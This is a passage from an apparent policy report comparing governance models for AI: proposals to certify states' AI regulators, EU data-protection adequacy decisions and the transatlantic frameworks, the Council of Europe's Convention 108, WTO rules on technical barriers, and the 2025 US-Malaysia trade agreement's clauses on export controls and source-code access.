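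EU members, unlike the poor countries in Guzman's account, had an authority that could stop one of them from signing alone. In March 2003 they authorised the Commission to negotiate for all of them, and in April 2004 the EU and the United States extended their existing customs agreement to cover container security. Any EU port that met the requirements could then join, and a joint working group was to develop minimum standards for ports and common ways of judging risk. American officers stayed in place, and member states could still arrange the details for particular ports within the common terms. No case reached the Court of Justice.

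The settlement was a bilateral deal with one large partner, but it worked like a uniform rule among that partner's members. It depended on a legal power over trade that few other groups of countries have given to a common institution.

### A proposal to certify states for AI

Trager and colleagues propose applying the aviation method to civilian AI, meaning all AI except what states build for military, intelligence and similar purposes. States would found an International AI Organization to set minimum standards with national regulators, and each state would write those standards into its own law. The organisation would then certify states, not companies, after checking both their laws and their ability to enforce them.

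Trade restrictions would enforce the certificate. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. In the stronger version, a state must adopt these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Sanctions usually fail because each government hopes others will bear the cost. These restrictions would apply automatically when a state lost its certificate, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

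Trager and colleagues suggest three kinds of licence as examples of what the standards might require. Developers would need the first to build or release a model trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and regulators would adjust this threshold as algorithms improve. The second would require AI companies to show that their systems were secure. The third would require operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips to account for the chips, report customers who train the most powerful models and turn away unlicensed ones. The proposal therefore combines safety requirements, such as evaluating a model's risks, with the security requirements that dominate chip exports.

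Trager and colleagues borrow most clearly from aviation in proposing to inspect governments. They would also let a state run its own checks alongside the international ones, as the FAA does, and would offer help to states that fall short. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. A small country could also ask the AI organisation to monitor its companies directly, which would save it the cost of building a regulator.

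Certifying countries rather than companies also protects secrets. Foreign inspectors inside a leading AI company might learn how it trains its models, so the home regulator would do the inspecting and share as little information as possible with other countries. This arrangement is probably necessary for the United States or China to agree, but it weakens verification where the risk is greatest, because the most advanced companies' own governments would be vouching for them.

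Trager and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with their proposal. Major powers share an interest in safe skies, but their interests in AI diverge, and some may use the organisation to learn about rivals. Even writing a standard may require secret knowledge. If a company finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, a fixed computing threshold will miss them, and the company's government may not want to explain why the threshold should change. If a large market left, others could follow. Trager and colleagues argue that the trade restrictions would fit world trade law, which allows measures for safety and essential security as long as they are not disguised protectionism.

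Border checks are harder to copy for AI than Trager and colleagues allow. An airliner has a registration mark and has to land on a runway, where officials can stop it. A machine part designed with an uncertified model looks like any other, and a downloaded model does not pass through customs. They accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to evolve. Restricting chips looks more practical than restricting everything made with AI.

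Aviation standards also existed long before the inspections. The FAA's ratings began 48 years after the Chicago Convention, and ICAO's universal audits began 55 years after it. By then, regulators largely agreed on what competent oversight looked like. An AI certifier would have to judge governments while the meaning of competent oversight was still in dispute. A certificate based on vague standards could be worse than none, because it would open markets to companies that nobody had supervised properly.

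Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller club of allied countries could start sooner and share more information, but it would have less legitimacy elsewhere. They present the club and the global regime as compatible, with allies adding stricter rules to a common minimum. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues had also looked to ICAO, the IMO and the body that monitors countries' controls on money laundering as models for checking jurisdictions' compliance.

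Later proposals have mostly moved away from certifying states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of government AI institutes would audit the most powerful models and their developers' security, with authority to pause development. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a system centred on the United Nations and draws lessons from nuclear inspection, climate science, trade disputes and public health. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led that work, also co-wrote the 2023 proposal, which left open whether the new organisation should belong to the UN.

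*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead recommends that the United States concentrate on domestic arrangements, and argues that private governance bodies cross borders more easily than governments do. Aviation partly supports this argument, since IATA audits airlines from many countries without a treaty. But IATA cannot close a country's airspace to an airline that fails an audit, and an airline that ignores IATA's auditors still has to satisfy the governments that have that power.

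## Data protection: adequacy decisions, transatlantic deals and a treaty

The European Union decides whether another country's privacy law and regulator are good enough, much as the FAA judges foreign airline regulators. Companies in approved countries can receive Europeans' personal data more easily. The EU has given these approvals since 2000, and its highest court has twice struck down an approval for the United States. A treaty and a certification scheme also cover data protection, so the methods can be compared fairly directly.

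### How the EU approves a country

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights over information about them and requires organisations to have a legal reason for using it. To stop companies from escaping these duties by moving records to a server abroad, the GDPR forbids transfers of personal data to other countries unless they meet one of a few conditions. A 1995 EU directive contained a similar ban.

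The simplest condition is an adequacy decision, a formal finding by the European Commission, the EU's executive, that a country protects personal data adequately. Data can then go there as freely as from France to Germany. A Portuguese retailer that stored customer records with a company in São Paulo generally needed special contract clauses until the Commission approved Brazil in January 2026.

In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that "adequate" protection means protection "essentially equivalent" to what people have inside the EU. The other country's laws can take a different form as long as they work about as well in practice. The GDPR requires the Commission to consider the country's laws and respect for human rights, including the access that police and intelligence agencies have to the data. It must also consider whether an independent regulator enforces the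 rules and what international commitments the country has made.

The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* sets out the formal steps:

1. The Commission proposes a decision, usually after long talks with the other government.
2. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an opinion.
3. Representatives of the EU countries approve the proposal.
4. The Commission adopts the decision.

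The Commission must review each approval at least every four years, and it can suspend, amend or withdraw one if protection gets worse. The arrangement is mixed because the Commission applies a single test country by country.

Companies in countries without approval can use standard contractual clauses, a contract the Commission has written. The sender and recipient sign it without changes, and the recipient promises protection close to the EU's. Since 2020 the sender has also had to check whether local law, especially on surveillance, would stop the recipient from keeping that promise. If so, the sender must add protection, such as encryption with keys held in Europe, or stop sending data.

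Regulators have enforced this duty. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Facebook users' data to the United States under the clauses. It fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, largely because staff in China had access to European users' data.

The transfer rule also applies to online AI services. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was unlawfully sending German users' data to China, and reported its app to Apple and Google. The rule does not apply to DeepSeek models that German companies run on their own computers, since no data leaves the country.

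### The approved countries

The Commission's approvals cover 16 countries and territories and one international body, the European Patent Organisation. The opinions in the table came from the European Data Protection Board or, before 2018, from its predecessor.

| Approved | Regulators' opinion | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1999 | July 2000 |
| Canada (commercial organisations) | January 2001 | December 2001 |
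| Argentina | October 2002 | June 2003 |
| Guernsey | June 2003 | November 2003 |
| Isle of Man | November 2003 | April 2004 |
| Jersey | October 2007 | May 2008 |
| Faroe Islands | October 2007 | March 2010 |
| Andorra | December 2009 | October 2010 |
| Israel | December 2009 | January 2011 |
| Uruguay | October 2010 | August 2012 |
| New Zealand | April 2011 | December 2012 |
| Japan | December 2018 | January 2019 |
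| United Kingdom | April 2021 | June 2021, renewed December 2025 |
| South Korea | September 2021 | December 2021 |
| United States (participating companies) | February 2023 | July 2023 |
| European Patent Organisation | May 2025 | July 2025 |
| Brazil | November 2025 | January 2026 |

These dates cover only the last stage, which took less than two months for Japan and 29 months for the Faroe Islands. The talks beforehand often take longer. Japan's began in 2017, two years before its approval. South Korea's also began in 2017 but stalled because its privacy commission had little power to investigate or punish companies. Parliament strengthened those powers in 2020, and approval followed in December 2021.

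The European Commission launched the formal procedure for Brazil's adequacy decision on 5 September 2025 and adopted the decision on 26 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted implementing decision on adequate level of protection*. Brazil adopted an adequacy decision for the EU in return. Both decisions cover companies and public bodies, which the European Commission (2026) called the widest scope the law allows. However, eucrim's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* notes an exclusion for certain public security transfers.

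The UK's approval was the first with an expiry date, because the EU expected British law to change after Brexit. The Commission extended the approval by six months in June 2025 while assessing a new British data law, and in December renewed it until the end of 2031.

The terms of approval differ between countries. Canada's approval does not cover public bodies, and Japan's depends on extra rules that the Japanese regulator wrote only for data from the EU. Most of these differences correspond to a gap in the country's own law, and the Commission publishes its reasons, so the system is fairly consistent.

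Reviews have been slow. The Commission's first review of the eleven approvals it made under the 1995 directive came in January 2024, when Switzerland's was 23 years old. The Commission kept all eleven, and EU justice commissioner Didier Reynders said the countries had brought their rules "into line with ours", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces extension of its adequacy decisions*. The Commission has never withdrawn an approval because a country's protection declined. The only two approvals that ended because of inadequate protection were American, and judges struck them down.

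### Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield

The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, so the Commission could not approve the whole country. In July 2000 it approved a scheme called Safe Harbour instead. Companies joining the scheme promised to follow seven principles, such as telling people why they collected their data and letting them see it, and confirmed this each year to the US Department of Commerce. If a company broke the promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could pursue it for deceiving the public. Companies could assess their own compliance, so there might be no outside check until an investigator responded to a complaint. The principles also did not apply whenever American national security or law enforcement required an exception.

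In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that American agencies were collecting data from large internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's regulator that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to a country where those agencies could reach it. The regulator replied that it was bound by the Commission's approval. The case went to the Court of Justice, which annulled Safe Harbour in October 2015. The judges found that the Commission had never established whether American law limited the government's access. They also held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications, with no remedy for the people concerned, violates the essence of their fundamental rights. They added that national regulators must investigate such complaints even when the Commission has approved a country.

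The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016. It imposed stricter duties on companies and gave Europeans free ways to settle complaints, with arbitration as a last resort. American officials gave written assurances about limits on surveillance, based partly on a 2014 directive from President Obama. They also created an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about intelligence agencies. European and American officials reviewed the scheme together every year, and the Commission found it adequate each time.

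The Court of Justice disagreed in July 2020, in a second case that began with a complaint by Schrems. It ruled that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no rights they could enforce against the US government in court. It also found that the ombudsperson did not make up for this, because the office was part of the State Department and nothing showed that it could give binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

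The Commission had commercial and diplomatic reasons to keep the deal, so it was a weak check on its own approval. A student's complaint did more to check the deal than three annual reviews. Both annulments were also based mainly on what the American government could do with the data, which no company could promise to prevent. An agreement on AI safety could have the same gap if it bound a foreign developer but ignored the power of the developer's government to demand the model's weights or order the removal of safeguards.

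### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe judgment

In October 2022, President Biden responded to the second ruling with Executive Order 14086. It requires intelligence collection to be necessary and proportionate, and it gives Europeans a new way to complain. An official in the office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates first, and the complainant can then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, which can issue binding orders. Despite its name, the court is part of the executive branch, and the attorney general set it up by regulation.

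At the end, the complainant receives a standard reply that the review either found no violation or led to a suitable remedy. The reply does not reveal whether any surveillance took place, so outsiders can learn very little about how well the system works.

The Commission approved the new EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. As with the earlier schemes, companies sign up with the Department of Commerce and the FTC enforces their commitments. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that more than 3,700 companies were taking part in November 2026.

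Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the approval as an ordinary user of online services. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. Pingen and Wahl (2025), in *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, summarise the reasoning:

- **Independence.** The attorney general appoints the review court's judges after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog on surveillance, and can dismiss them only for good cause.
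- **Legal form.** Congress did not create the review court, but the EU test asks for equivalent safeguards and not for identical institutions.
- **Bulk collection.** Agencies do not need a judge's permission before collecting data in bulk, because the review court can examine the collection afterwards.

According to Pingen and Wahl, data protection groups objected that President Trump could revoke the order at any time and had shown he would dismiss members of bodies whose independence the law protects.

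The General Court avoided much of this objection by judging the facts as they stood in July 2023, under the previous president. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, points out that the Court of Justice had earlier looked at the situation at the time of the challenge. The difference matters for durability because, under the General Court's approach, a framework can pass in court even after the safeguards that justified it have disappeared. Only the Commission or a new case can then deal with the change.

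Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. He objects that the review court's judges are not independent, that the court was created without a statute, that bulk collection does not require prior approval, and that the president can secretly update the permitted purposes of bulk collection. None of these grounds directly challenges the choice of date. The Court of Justice let Microsoft join the case on the Commission's side because it found the company had a direct interest in the result (Microsoft's *Protecting privacy as a fundamental right while supporting transatlantic data flows* (2026)). The appeal was still pending in late November 2026.

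### Changes to the American watchdogs

Two of the bodies behind the framework changed soon after President Trump returned to office. One was the oversight board, which helps choose the review court's judges and is supposed to review the complaints system. In January 2025 the administration removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one member when it needs three to act as a board. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, said in *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) that the Commission's decision mentions the board 31 times and stresses its independence. Beth Williams, the remaining member, responded to such worries by saying that the staff were still working on the European project and that the board had lost its quorum before.

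Two of the dismissed members sued. A district court ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling. It later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar dispute about the FTC.

That dispute began when Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter because her work did not fit his administration's priorities. The FTC's founding statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the European Commission had cited this protection in its 2023 adequacy decision. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove commissioners without such a reason.

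Schrems's campaign group, noyb, demanded the same day that the Commission withdraw its approval. It counted 259 places where the decision relies on the FTC (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). A month later the European Data Protection Board's chair, Anu Talus, asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework (*US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026).

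The framework's survival after the ruling depends partly on how strictly the EU reads its own test. The GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether a country has an independent regulator, which could make independence one factor among several. Max Noll, in Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), argues that independence is a precondition, because EU treaties require independent supervision and the Court of Justice has insisted on it even for regulators that oversee only private companies. Noll has the stronger legal argument, but the General Court has tolerated different institutional forms, which gives the Commission some support for the looser reading.

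American and European officials defended the framework at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Department of Commerce, said that the FTC still has the duty and the power to enforce companies' promises. He added that a complaint goes first to the company, then to an independent dispute body and finally to arbitration, so few would reach the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework and leaves the standard clauses intact. The Commission was still assessing the matter with American officials, according to Duball, and Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge.

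Greenstein's point about complaints is weak evidence that the FTC's independence is unimportant. Companies answer complaints and accept arbitration partly because a regulator backs the process, so there can be few FTC cases even if that independence matters.

Noll suggests the president could restore the FTC's independence in data protection cases through an executive order like Biden's. But he doubts there is enough good faith for this, since the members removed from the oversight board say their dismissal already violated Biden's order.

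Safe Harbour lasted 15 years and Privacy Shield four before court rulings annulled them, and the Data Privacy Framework had lasted almost three and a half by December 2026. Each time, the American safeguards depended on a letter, a directive or an order that a later president could change without Congress. The terms nevertheless became stricter after each annulment, from no surveillance safeguards in 2000 to a body with binding powers in 2022, because thousands of companies wanted a legal way to move data.

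### Convention 108

Convention 108, a data protection treaty, is older than any of these approvals. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in 1981, and it took effect in 1985. By 2025, 55 states had joined: all 46 members of the Council, eight countries outside Europe (Argentina, Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia and Uruguay) and Russia, which remained a party after the Council expelled it in 2022.

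Members must write basic principles into their law, such as collecting data for a stated purpose and keeping it accurate and secure. A 2001 protocol requires the states that ratified it to have independent regulators. The convention's committee can interpret the text and propose changes, but it cannot inspect a member's laws or practice. European members, unlike those in Africa and Latin America, are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights, where citizens can bring cases directly.

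The Council adopted a modernised version, Convention 108+, in 2018. Under it, a committee would assess a country's law before the country joined and check periodically whether members kept to the rules. The committee would have some of the power that ICAO gained over aviation regulators in the 1990s, though it could only make recommendations. To take effect, the update needed ratification by every party or, from October 2023, by 38 of them. By 2025 a little over 30 had ratified it, so it was not in force. Governments that accepted the original principles decades ago have been slower to accept checks by the committee.

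The EU counts membership of the treaty in a country's favour when deciding whether to approve it, but Mexico, Morocco and Senegal have joined and lack approval. Canada, Japan and New Zealand have approval without having joined. The treaty has reached more countries, but EU approval requires more of each country and is backed by courts.

### Certifying companies instead of countries

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum takes a third approach by certifying individual companies. The United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Singapore and Taiwan set it up in 2022 to extend an older scheme among Pacific economies, and it began issuing its own certificates in 2025. A company answers a common list of questions about how it handles data. An approved private certifier checks the answers, repeats the check every year and handles complaints. A public regulator in the company's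 home country can act if the company breaks its commitments.

The scheme is easier to join than the EU's list because countries do not need equivalent privacy laws, but this also makes a certificate less useful. Stricter national laws still apply, so a certificate does not allow a transfer out of the EU, and Japan had to agree that companies would not use the older scheme to pass on Europeans' data. Only about a hundred companies joined the older scheme in more than a decade, compared with thousands in the transatlantic frameworks.

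Verification is the main concern, because companies pay their own certifiers. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, an American firm that certified companies under the Pacific scheme, of misleading the public about its other privacy seals. TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it claimed to carry out. The case shows that paid certifiers can neglect their checks, but also that a regulator with authority over them can catch them doing so.

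### Why privacy laws spread

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar, has counted national privacy laws for more than a decade. He found 76 countries with one in 2011, 120 in 2017, 145 in 2021 and 172 in early 2025. He counts a law if it covers most of the private sector, contains a minimum set of principles and has some official means of enforcement, which excludes the United States. Because a country with a good statute still counts if its regulator is inactive, the series doesn't measure how well people's data is protected.

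Many of these laws resemble European ones. In 2012, Greenleaf checked 33 laws from outside Europe for ten features that set European standards apart from weaker international guidelines, and found that the average law had about seven. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, attributes such copying to what she calls the "Brussels effect". Companies that must follow EU rules to sell in Europe often follow them everywhere, and then have reason to want similar rules at home.

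Some scholars give more weight to other causes. Paul Schwartz compared Japan with the United States in 2019 and found that the EU had negotiated with both and adapted to each. He also argued that a single general law is easier to copy than the patchwork of American laws. In 2021, Lee Bygrave pointed to the "Strasbourg effect" of Convention 108, named after the Council of Europe's home city. In West Africa, a binding regional act of 2010 required governments to pass privacy laws.

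The best evidence that EU approval influences other countries' laws comes from countries that changed a particular rule while seeking it. South Korea strengthened its regulator after the regulator's weak powers had delayed talks with the Commission, much as Mexico changed its aviation law to regain the FAA's top rating. The trade benefit is moderate. Martina Ferracane and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an approval raises digital trade by 6 to 14 percent.

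EU approval can hardly explain most of the 172 laws, because the EU has approved so few countries and many governments never seriously tried to qualify. Some may have hoped to qualify later, and others wanted to reassure foreign clients or use standard clauses more easily. A clean statistical test is difficult because almost every country trades with Europe, and most had access to the same European texts at the same time.

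### Whether approvals follow trade

Critics say the Commission approves the countries it wants to trade with. Brazil's approval came nine days after the EU signed a trade agreement with Mercosur, the South American bloc that includes Brazil. The official announcement, as reproduced by Portugal Global, called the decisions a building block for trade and a geopolitical signal. No African country has an approval, although several have had privacy laws for many years.

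The Commission admits that trade affects which countries it talks to first. In a 2017 policy paper, it listed commercial ties and the volume of data flows among its reasons for choosing countries, along with a country's role as a privacy model for its region. The Commission tells critics that trade does not lower the standard. It says that because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, it keeps these talks separate from trade negotiations and will not bargain over the level of protection. The United States has been less strict about this separation. In a 2025 trade deal, it got Indonesia to promise to recognise American data protection as adequate.

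Some refusals support the Commission's position. India asked for an adequacy decision during trade talks more than a decade ago and did not get one. European regulators criticised exemptions in Australia's data protection law in 2001, such as the one for small businesses, and Australia still has no adequacy decision.

The EU's treatment of surveillance is harder to defend. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's earlier bulk interception system had violated the right to privacy, and a month later the Commission approved the UK's data protection as adequate. Britain had replaced the law by then, so the two decisions do not contradict each other. But American officials have long complained that the EU holds the United States to limits on intelligence work that it cannot fully impose on its own members, because national security remains largely outside EU law.

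The Commission's approvals of data transfers to the United States are the critics' best evidence. The Commission approved the third framework even though the Court of Justice had found the first two unlawful and the European Parliament had advised against the third.

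## Trade agreements and the safety and security clauses in them

Trade agreements have mostly limited the safety rules that a government may apply to imports, because governments sometimes use such rules to protect local companies. Under European privacy law, by contrast, countries adopt stricter rules to gain easier access to the European market. Since October 2025 the United States has also used trade agreements to spread security requirements, offering lower tariffs to partners that promise to follow its export controls.

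### Safety rules under the World Trade Organization

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade took effect in 1995 and binds all 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It covers compulsory product requirements and the tests that show whether a product meets them. A government may regulate to protect health, safety, national security or the environment, and it chooses the level of protection.

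If Kenya decides to require tests of the AI software in insulin pumps, WTO rules require it to apply the same tests to pumps from Denmark, the United States and its own factories. The tests must not restrict trade more than necessary given the risk, but Kenya could easily defend strict tests because a faulty pump can kill. Kenya must also base the rule on relevant international standards, unless they would not work for its purpose. If the rule departs from those standards and could significantly affect trade, Kenya has to notify other WTO members while the draft can still change. The WTO recommends allowing 60 days for comments, and then normally six months between publication and enforcement.

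WTO judges presume that a government's rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows an international standard. This protection encourages countries to adopt similar rules without negotiating a treaty on each product. The incentive is weaker for AI because the standards are new. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems but does not set a threshold that a model must meet.

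Indonesia's case against the United States over clove cigarettes shows how the WTO's uniform rule of equal treatment works in practice. A 2009 American law banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove but left menthol on sale. Most clove cigarettes in the American market came from Indonesia, while most menthol ones were American. In 2012 WTO judges accepted that the United States could ban flavours to discourage young people from smoking, but found that it had treated the Indonesian product less favourably. The United States kept its law, and in 2014 the two governments settled the dispute through a bilateral deal in which the United States made promises on other trade matters.

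The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a dispute can now appeal and leave it unresolved, which has weakened enforcement.

The agreement has two other limits that matter for AI. It applies to goods, including the software in an insulin pump, but a chatbot used over the internet is more likely to count as a service, and WTO rules on domestic regulation of services are looser. The agreement also doesn't require countries to have safety rules, so Kenya could leave its insulin pumps untested without breaking any obligation to its trading partners.

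### How members question one another's rules

Most disagreements never reach a judge. The committee that oversees the agreement meets three times a year, and any member can put another member's rule on the agenda as a "specific trade concern". Officials from the regulating country answer, other governments may join in, and the WTO publishes the minutes. The committee cannot order a member to change its rule.

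In 2015 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada questioned Chinese rules that would have required suppliers of computer equipment for banks to hand over source code, the human-readable instructions from which engineers build a program. China suspended the rules that April. American companies and officials were also lobbying Beijing directly, so these questions probably explain only part of China's decision.

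Members have used the same procedure for AI. The European Commission notified its draft AI Act in 2021, more than two years before the EU adopted the law, and China raised it in the committee. Foreign governments could therefore comment on the planned testing requirements while legislators were still changing them.

Members send the WTO around 4,000 notices of new product rules a year, so outsiders can easily find out what a rule requires. They learn less about how officials apply it. The WTO has no inspectors for product rules, and the committee mostly hears about problems that exporters notice. Exporters have reason to complain about tests that are too strict, but not about tests that are too lax.

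### Testing a product once for two markets

Even when two countries have equally strict rules, an exporter may have to pay for testing twice. The European Union and the United States tried to fix this with a mutual recognition agreement, which they signed in May 1998 and which took effect that December. Each side kept its own rules, but a laboratory in Germany could test a telephone against American requirements and American regulators would accept the result. The agreement covered six sectors, and its outcomes differed between them.

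| Sector | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Worked |
| Electromagnetic interference | Worked |
| Recreational boats | Took effect, for a small trade |
| Electrical safety | The EU suspended its part in 2003 |
| Medical devices | Never fully took effect |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Stalled, then restarted under a new text in 2017 |

Recognition worked where the American regulator already wanted to rely on outside laboratories. The Federal Communications Commission was then handing routine equipment approvals to private certifiers. A badly tested telephone might cause interference but was unlikely to kill anyone, and the commission could still order it off the market.

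The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which was responsible for electrical safety in American workplaces, accredits testing laboratories itself. It insisted on reviewing European laboratories as it reviewed American ones, but European officials thought they had already settled the matter by vouching for those laboratories.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had three years to decide whether European inspectors were as good as its own, but did not finish in time. In 2012, Congress gave it clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections. The agreement's new text followed in 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA had assessed and accepted the inspectorates of all 28 EU countries, more than 20 years after the agreement was first signed.

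Trade officials had negotiated the agreement, but safety regulators would take the blame if a foreign laboratory missed a fault. The regulators cooperated once they had examined their counterparts directly, much as the FAA assesses foreign aviation authorities. An agreement to accept another country's AI tests would face the same problem, and regulators also don't yet agree on what a competent test is.

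### What Malaysia agreed to

President Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The American Presidency Project publishes the main text as *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Malaysia had strong reasons to sign. The United States was its largest export market, buying RM198.65 billion of goods in 2024. It had also threatened a 24 percent tariff, which it lowered to 19 percent during the talks.

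The agreement between the United States and Malaysia replaces mutual recognition with recognition in one direction. Under article 2.2, Malaysia must admit, without further testing or certification, American goods that meet American or international standards. The United States makes no equivalent promise about Malaysian goods. Malaysia would have little room to require extra tests for an American hospital scanner that contains AI software. The clause is harder to apply where the United States has no rule for the AI component, because it is then unclear what the product must comply with.

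Malaysia did keep some checks. Its Islamic affairs department will still audit the American bodies that certify halal food, according to the trade ministry (MITI) in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). This is close to the approach that eventually worked for medicines, in which one regulator examines another before trusting its certificates.

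The security requirements are in section 5. Article 5.1 concerns imports from other countries. For example, if the United States restricts Chinese networking equipment as a security risk and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure with equivalent effect or agree on a timetable with Washington to address a "shared economic or national security concern".

Article 5.2 covers exports and is broader. Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" through its own regulatory process. It must also stop its companies from "backfilling", which means taking over sales that American companies have had to give up. The phrase "in force" has no date attached, so the obligation seems to include controls that the United States adopts later. Malaysia would then have to keep changing its rules to match decisions it had no say in.

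A bilateral deal can extend one government's rule to another country. BIS already claims authority over American chips in Malaysian data centres, but it depends heavily on local officials to find and prosecute smugglers. If Malaysia wrote the same controls into its own law, its customs officers and courts could enforce them. Under BIS's 2024 licence exception, countries match US controls voluntarily and item by item, whereas Malaysia's agreement covers every control and rewards it mainly with a lower tariff.

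The United States promised little in return on export controls, agreeing only that it "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when administering them. BIS still included Malaysia in its November 2026 licence rule, as well as Indonesia, which had signed a similar agreement.

The main text gives American officials no right to inspect Malaysian data centres, read licensing records or interview customs officers. Malaysia must provide information on certain industrial subsidies if the United States asks, but it has no such duty to report on chips. American officials would have to rely on BIS's existing checks, intelligence and voluntary cooperation to learn whether Malaysia was complying.

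Each government enforces the agreement itself. Under article 7.4, a party that believes the other has broken a promise may review the agreement and act under its own law, though it should consult first "when practicable". No panel or arbitrator decides who is right. The clause formally gives both sides the same rights, but a tariff imposed by Malaysia's largest customer is a much greater threat than one Malaysia could impose in return. Article 7.5 lets either side leave on 180 days' notice.

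### Whether Malaysia could still examine an AI system

Under article 3.4, Malaysia may not require American companies to hand over or give access to their technology, production methods, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. A regulator or court may still demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, if it protects the code from disclosure. The article also exempts government purchases, rules that protect the financial system and some software for critical infrastructure.

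Its effect on AI safety depends on what a regulator wants to see:

- If an AI system in a Malaysian hospital harmed a patient, investigators could demand its source code. This is the clearest use of the exception.
- Malaysia probably could not require every American developer to deposit its training code before launching a product. The regulator might call each review a "specific examination", but the United States could answer that a demand made of every company is a condition of doing business.
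- Reports of serious incidents should be allowed, since a company can describe what went wrong without giving away its technology. The same is probably true of summaries of safety tests.
- A demand for model weights is the hardest case, even after an accident.

The ban is wider than the exception, which creates a difficulty with weights. Weights are surely "proprietary knowledge", but they are not source code in the usual sense, because no engineer writes them. An American developer could argue that investigators are allowed to have the code but not the weights. The code that runs a large model can be short and fairly standard, so an investigator would learn little from reading it about why the model gave dangerous advice.

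Regulators can learn a lot about a model without its weights by querying it, as any paying customer can. It would be hard to accuse Malaysia of extracting secrets by doing this. Some tests require more access, such as to a version with the safeguards switched off or a record of the model's internal reasoning. It is unclear whether demanding such access counts as requiring "access to a particular technology", and the agreement has no tribunal to decide.

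MITI reads the exception broadly, telling the public that Malaysia can still obtain information or technology for law enforcement, national security, financial audits and official investigations. It also points out that Malaysia has accepted similar clauses before. One of them, in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, covers only the source code of mass-market software. The wording of article 3.4 supports the ministry's reading on investigations, but less clearly on access to technology other than code.

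The ban in article 3.4 does not apply to government procurement, so a Malaysian health ministry that buys an American AI system could make full testing part of the contract. That would protect patients in public hospitals, but not people who use the same company's product privately.

The clause protects only American companies, so Malaysia could still demand model weights from a Chinese developer before allowing the developer's product on the market. Malaysia's safety requirements would then be stricter for Chinese companies than for American ones, for reasons unrelated to risk. To treat all developers alike, Malaysia would have to drop the demand for everyone.

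### What counts as a shared concern

Critics in Malaysia objected that article 5.1 would force a neutral country to follow American sanctions. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, replied that the country has to act only when an issue affects both countries' economic or security interests. It said the two governments must first discuss the issue, and Malaysia then decides according to its own laws and interests.

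The word "shared" supports part of this interpretation. However, article 5.1 as signed describes an American notice followed by a Malaysian measure, and does not require the two governments to agree first that the concern is shared. The only thing they clearly have to agree on is the timetable, if Malaysia wants one.

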